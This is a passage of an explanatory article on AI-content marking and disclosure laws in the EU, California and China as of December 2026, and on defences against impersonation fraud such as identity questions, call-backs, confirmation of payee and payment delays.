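A missing mark does not prove that a person made something, and may not even be a reason to trust it more. Suppose 1,000 pictures include 690 real photographs, 300 AI-generated pictures by honest people and ten by fraudsters. Of the honest AI pictures, 90% carry a mark, but the fraudsters have removed theirs. All 270 marked pictures then come from honest people, so a viewer who distrusted marked pictures would suspect no fraudsters. The 730 unmarked pictures include all ten frauds, a rate of 1.4%, slightly higher than the 1% in the whole collection.

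Some fraudsters leave marks in place, which can expose them. The value of marks against fraud therefore depends on how many criminals use a service that adds them and never remove them.

### Marking and disclosure laws in December 2026

Governments increasingly require AI companies to add these marks. The European Union, California and China have such laws in force, but the laws differ in what they cover.

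| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Content that needs a hidden mark | Text, images, audio and video | Images, audio and video | Files of AI-generated content, including text |
| Content that needs a visible label | Deepfakes and some published text | From 2027, advertisements that prominently feature a synthetic performer | Text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes |

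Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative systems to mark the output in a machine-readable form, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Organisations that use these systems must disclose deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text published on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) adds that people must be told when they are dealing with an interactive system such as a chatbot. Fines for failing to mark content can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

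About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how companies can comply with the Act. The Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that no single technique meets all four requirements. The code therefore generally combines signed metadata with a watermark. IPTC (2026), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, says that C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata.

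Under the code, plain text that cannot carry metadata needs only one kind of mark, according to National Law Review's *AI-Generated Content in the European Union* (2026). The code also makes forensic detection optional. This approach looks for traces of AI in content without relying on marks, and the code's drafters judged that it is not yet mature enough to meet the Act's standards. The best results on ordinary AI text would suggest a less cautious view, but the code also covers audio and video, and detection used to meet a legal duty has to work on material that people have tried to disguise.

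Signatories must also give the public a free way to check for their marks. Only a company's own detector can currently read its watermark, so a fact-checker has to upload a picture to one provider after another. Using more detectors also raises the chance of a false alarm. If each of 20 detectors wrongly flags one unmarked text in 10,000, a text that goes through all 20 has about a one in 500 chance of being flagged at least once. IPTC quotes a commitment to fix this by 2 February 2027, either with a shared standard that sends each query to the right detector or with a readable signpost in the content that names the detector.

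California's AI Transparency Act doesn't cover text, as Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) points out, so it doesn't address phishing emails. It originally applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. An amendment, SB 1000, removed that threshold on 30 September 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws* (2026). Where technically feasible, providers must now include a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that identifies the provider, the system, the time and whether the system created or altered the content. They must also offer a free verification tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

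SB 1000 exempts certain minor alterations, including cropping, colour changes and the removal of background noise, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. Exempting noise removal spares people whose call software has only cleaned up their real voices. Some audio detectors wrongly flag these people.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) requires social networks, search engines and other large platforms to detect and display provenance data from 1 January 2027, and bars them from knowingly stripping it where they can avoid doing so. From the same date, websites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly offer generators that fail to add the required disclosures. This only partly closes the gap left by downloadable models, because users can still remove the marking software or get the model elsewhere. From 2028, manufacturers must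 build signed or otherwise embedded records into new cameras and phones.

California has also legislated more directly against false identity. From January 2027, companies with more than $500 million in annual US revenue may not pass off a customer service chatbot as a human, and must disclose that it is an AI system if a reasonable customer could be misled. The ban applies even if all the chatbot's answers are accurate.

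China's rules were the first of the three to take effect. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them in March 2025 with a mandatory technical standard, according to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content* (2025). They require both visible labels and labels hidden in a file's metadata. Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) reports that app stores must ask developers whether their apps offer generative AI and check their labelling materials. Online platforms must verify and preserve the labels, according to AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). The Chinese system therefore depends less on one company than the others do, because a platform may detect a label that the person posting the content has not declared.

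All of these laws depend on businesses that have something to lose by breaking them. A criminal who is already committing fraud has little reason to fear a labelling fine. The laws can make honest AI content easier to recognise and help catch careless criminals who use mainstream services, but they do not stop a fraudster who has a private copy of a model.

### Why a question can reveal more than a text

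Watermarks and signatures provide information about files, but to check whether a request really comes from a colleague, it is often easier to question the colleague. Schnell explains the advantage of questioning through Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with unseen respondents and tries to tell a machine from a human. The interrogator can follow up on a surprising answer or return to an inconsistency, while software that examines a finished essay can only analyze the text it is given.

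Schnell expresses this with the same measure of distance, TV, that limits the detection of machine text. Each way of questioning produces one range of likely conversations with a genuine respondent and another with an impostor. The interrogator looks for the approach that drives these as far apart as possible:

smallest error = ½(1 − the largest TV that any way of questioning can produce)

In the earlier example of plain and colourful messages, TV was 0.2 and the best possible judge was wrong 40% of the time. Suppose the recipient instead asks about something only the two colleagues know, and the real colleague answers correctly 95% of the time and an impostor 5% of the time. TV is then 0.9, and the best possible judge is wrong only 5% of the time. Even flawless writing would not help the impostor answer, because the question tests knowledge.

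Choosing each question based on the last answer can help further. An impostor who has read the colleague's public posts may know where the two had lunch on Friday, but a follow-up question about what they discussed there might still expose the impostor. Schnell points out that an interrogator who can adapt is also free to use a fixed list of questions, so the best adaptive strategy can never be worse than the best fixed list.

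Schnell gives the example of a teacher who suspects that an AI system wrote a student's essay. The teacher can ask why the student chose an example, where a quotation came from, or what would follow from a different assumption. These questions test whether the student understands the essay, which may matter more to the teacher than who wrote it. Similarly, in cases of suspected fraud, a question about shared knowledge works equally well against human and AI impostors, whereas an impostor can easily answer no to "Are you a bot?"

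In 2024, a Ferrari executive exposed a caller with a cloned voice by asking which book the real chief executive had recommended a few days earlier. Such questions can fail, however, because a fraudster who has taken over an email or messaging account can search years of conversations for the answer. Honest people also forget things, and Schnell warns that performance under questioning depends on time pressure and how easily someone speaks.

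If one urgent request in 1,000 is fraudulent and real colleagues fail an identity question 5% of the time, about 50 honest people will fail for every impostor who does. A wrong answer therefore calls for further checks before anyone is accused. Families and companies can reduce these failures by agreeing on a code word in advance, provided they never send it through an account that an attacker could read.

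### Calling back

To check a request by call-back, the recipient ends the call or leaves the message unanswered, then rings the supposed sender on a number obtained before the request arrived. Even a perfect voice imitation fails this test, because the call goes to the real person's phone. To pass, a fraudster would have to take over that phone line or alter the organisation's record of the number.

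The organisation needs to place the confirming call itself, because at Fideuram the fraudsters made that call. Calling a number given in the suspicious email is no safer, since whoever wrote the email chose the number. Some fraudsters prepare for call-backs by first sending a harmless-looking notice that a supplier's phone number has changed. An organisation should therefore call the old number to confirm the change before updating its records.

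Call-backs are practical for companies because few payments need them. Suppose a company pays 5,000 invoices a year and 50 of them involve new bank details. At ten minutes per call, checking those 50 takes about eight hours, compared with more than 800 hours for all 5,000. The rule has to cover orders from senior people too, because employees will hesitate to check an order from their chairman unless the company has told both them and the chairman that the check is required.

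This procedure does not work when the two people have never dealt with each other before. A tenant who finds a flat online has no old phone number for the landlord and no shared memories to ask about. The best the tenant can do is look for an independent source, such as a public property register or the letting agency's main office.

### Checks on the payment

Banks can add checks that work even if the customer suspects nothing. When a customer enters the details of a new payee, a confirmation-of-payee system sends the name to the bank that holds the account, which replies that the name matches, nearly matches or does not match. Large UK banks introduced this check in 2020, and banks in the euro area have had to offer it since October 2025. The check is useful against messages such as "I am your landlord, and my bank details have changed", because the new account will often be in somebody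 else's name.

A fraudster can get around the name check by opening an account in a similar name or by explaining the mismatch in advance. For example, a victim who has been told that the account belongs to the landlord's accountant will expect the warning and ignore it. A match proves only that the account has the name the customer typed, not that its owner is honest or has a flat to let.

Delaying a payment gives the customer time to think and the bank time to ask questions. This matters most for fast payments, because criminals can move stolen money through several accounts within minutes. Since October 2024, UK banks have been allowed to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

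A delay does an honest customer much less harm than a refusal, so a bank can delay a payment on weaker evidence. Suppose a fraudulent payment averages $2,000, a delay saves the money in 30% of cases, and each needless delay costs an honest customer $5 in inconvenience. Delaying a fraudulent payment then saves $600 on average. By the formula for acting on a flag, the delay is worthwhile if more than 5 / 605, or about 0.8%, of the delayed payments are fraudulent. Delaying payment for a house purchase that has to complete that day could do hundreds of times more harm, so the bank would need far stronger evidence.

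Reimbursement rules change who has a reason to pay for these checks. Suppose a control would cost a bank £1 million a year and prevent £3 million in fraud losses. The bank gains nothing by introducing it if customers bear all the losses, but if the bank bears half, it saves £1.5 million, which is £500,000 more than the control costs. The UK's rules split the cost of each reimbursement equally between the bank that sent the money and the one that received it. The receiving bank therefore has a reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect payments, since the victim's bank cannot inspect those accounts.

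Total losses to this type of fraud fell by about 21% under the UK reimbursement rules, according to the Frontier Economics evaluation described earlier. This suggests that the rules' benefit outweighed any carelessness among customers who expected their money back, which is one objection to reimbursement. The evaluation's figures imply that about £275 million a year was still being lost.

When the UK's reimbursement rules took effect, they capped each claim at £85,000 and covered only payments within the country, so they would have done little for the victims of a fraud that sends money to Hong Kong.

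### Victims who trust the fraudster

Identity checks work best when someone is impersonating a person the victim already knows. They are much weaker in romance-baiting, where the victim's only relationship is with the fraudster. Calling back on a known number reaches the same fraudster who has been answering it for weeks. The person, team or AI system at the other end can also answer questions about past conversations, because it took part in them.

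The payment checks can fail for similar reasons. Victims of fake cryptocurrency investments often move money first to an account in their own name at a genuine cryptocurrency exchange, then send it on. The payee's name matches exactly, and the UK's reimbursement rules do not cover a transfer to an account the customer controls. Others pay in cash, like the British victim whose savings a courier collected, so no bank sees the payment.

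A delay may help if it gives a friend or relative time to intervene, but it also gives the fraudster time to reassure the victim. The bank can use the delay to question the customer. Schnell's argument applies here too, because a conversation can bring out facts that the payment record does not contain. An employee might ask whether the customer has ever met the person who asked for the payment, whether they have managed to withdraw any of their profits, and whether anyone has told them what to say to the bank.

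Fraudsters anticipate these questions and coach their victims to answer them. A customer who believes the bank is keeping them from a relationship or a fortune may say the money is for a new kitchen. The employee then has to decide whether to keep refusing an adult who has passed every identity check and wants to spend their own money.
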